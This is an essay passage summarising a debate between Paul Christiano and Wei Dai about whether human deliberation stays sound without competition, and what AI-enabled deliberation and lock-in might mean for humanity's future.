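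Suppose two rivals, Alice and Bob, need time to think. They could agree to a truce, but each would worry that the other was secretly getting ahead. Christiano proposes that they "decouple" thinking from competing. AI systems that reliably serve Alice and Bob would earn money for them and protect them while the two of them thought undisturbed. Once they knew what they wanted, they could tell the systems how to use the resources. Ideally, their conclusions wouldn't depend on how the competition had gone.

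He sees difficulties with this himself. Persuasion belongs to both activities, because Bob may be giving Alice a good argument or exploiting her fears, and the conversation looks much the same either way. Separating them would stop the manipulation but also stop them from learning from each other. The timing may also be wrong. Alice and Bob might gladly promise to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will win, but if the machines compete quickly and the humans talk slowly, Alice or Bob may have won before they reach an agreement.

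Christiano's instinct is to go slowly on moral enhancement. He thinks people needn't become much cleverer just because they could, and that the moral changes they have most reason to trust come from talking, raising new generations and altering themselves a little at a time. Going slowly would limit the damage any one improvement could do, but it would also leave people with their current capacities for a good while, along with the faults that made enhancement look attractive.

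The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that deliberation would go well on its own, and suggests that human deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition. Modern standards of evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment, and they spread by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' standard of living. Beliefs also serve partly to signal intelligence or loyalty, so standards of reasoning could drift at random, as fashions do. New technology such as cable news and social media can disrupt those standards without anyone intending it. Without competition to penalize bad thinking, there may be nothing left to correct the drift.

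His history also weakens the case for convergence. If societies came to share standards of reasoning because those without them lost wars, their agreement shows that the standards helped societies win, but not that free and thoughtful people would choose them.

Christiano accepts part of this. He is often grateful that competition gets rid of some dysfunctional ways of thinking, and he finds it slightly frightening to imagine a world where one can only wait for people to snap out of them. But he sees little evidence that societies decay permanently. Dai answers that nobody can observe the far future, and points to what he regards as serious decline around him. He says personal attacks have become normal in local policy discussions, and several people close to him became sure the 2020 election had been stolen from Donald Trump. These are anecdotes, and people in every period have thought standards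 were falling.

Dai guessed that humanity would lose more than half of its future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10 per cent to errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder errors. He thought competition might halve the first loss but mostly wouldn't prevent the second, so on his figures it would preserve about 5 per cent of the value. Neither of them derived these numbers from data, but the gap between their guesses reflects a disagreement about whether people who go wrong eventually notice without anyone forcing them to.

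Christiano's larger fear is that people will lock in a poor view before they have had the chance to notice its flaws. He would consider restricting some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible, such as instructing an AI never to let its user reconsider. Dai's worry calls for nearly the opposite, holding firmly to good standards of reasoning so that they don't drift. These remedies conflict because a society that enforces its present standards forever has locked in a method of reasoning, but it has no protection against drift if it lets every standard change.

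A partial way out is to treat standards for factual reasoning differently from moral views. A community can test, without deciding who is right about abortion, whether its ways of thinking still predict the weather, cure diseases and keep bridges standing. Poor results would be a sign that its reasoning had decayed in general, though good results wouldn't prove that its moral reasoning was sound. Christiano also suggests keeping some safe kinds of competition, with states trying to be better places to live instead of fighting wars. People could then leave a community whose thinking had gone wrong, if they could still tell that it had.
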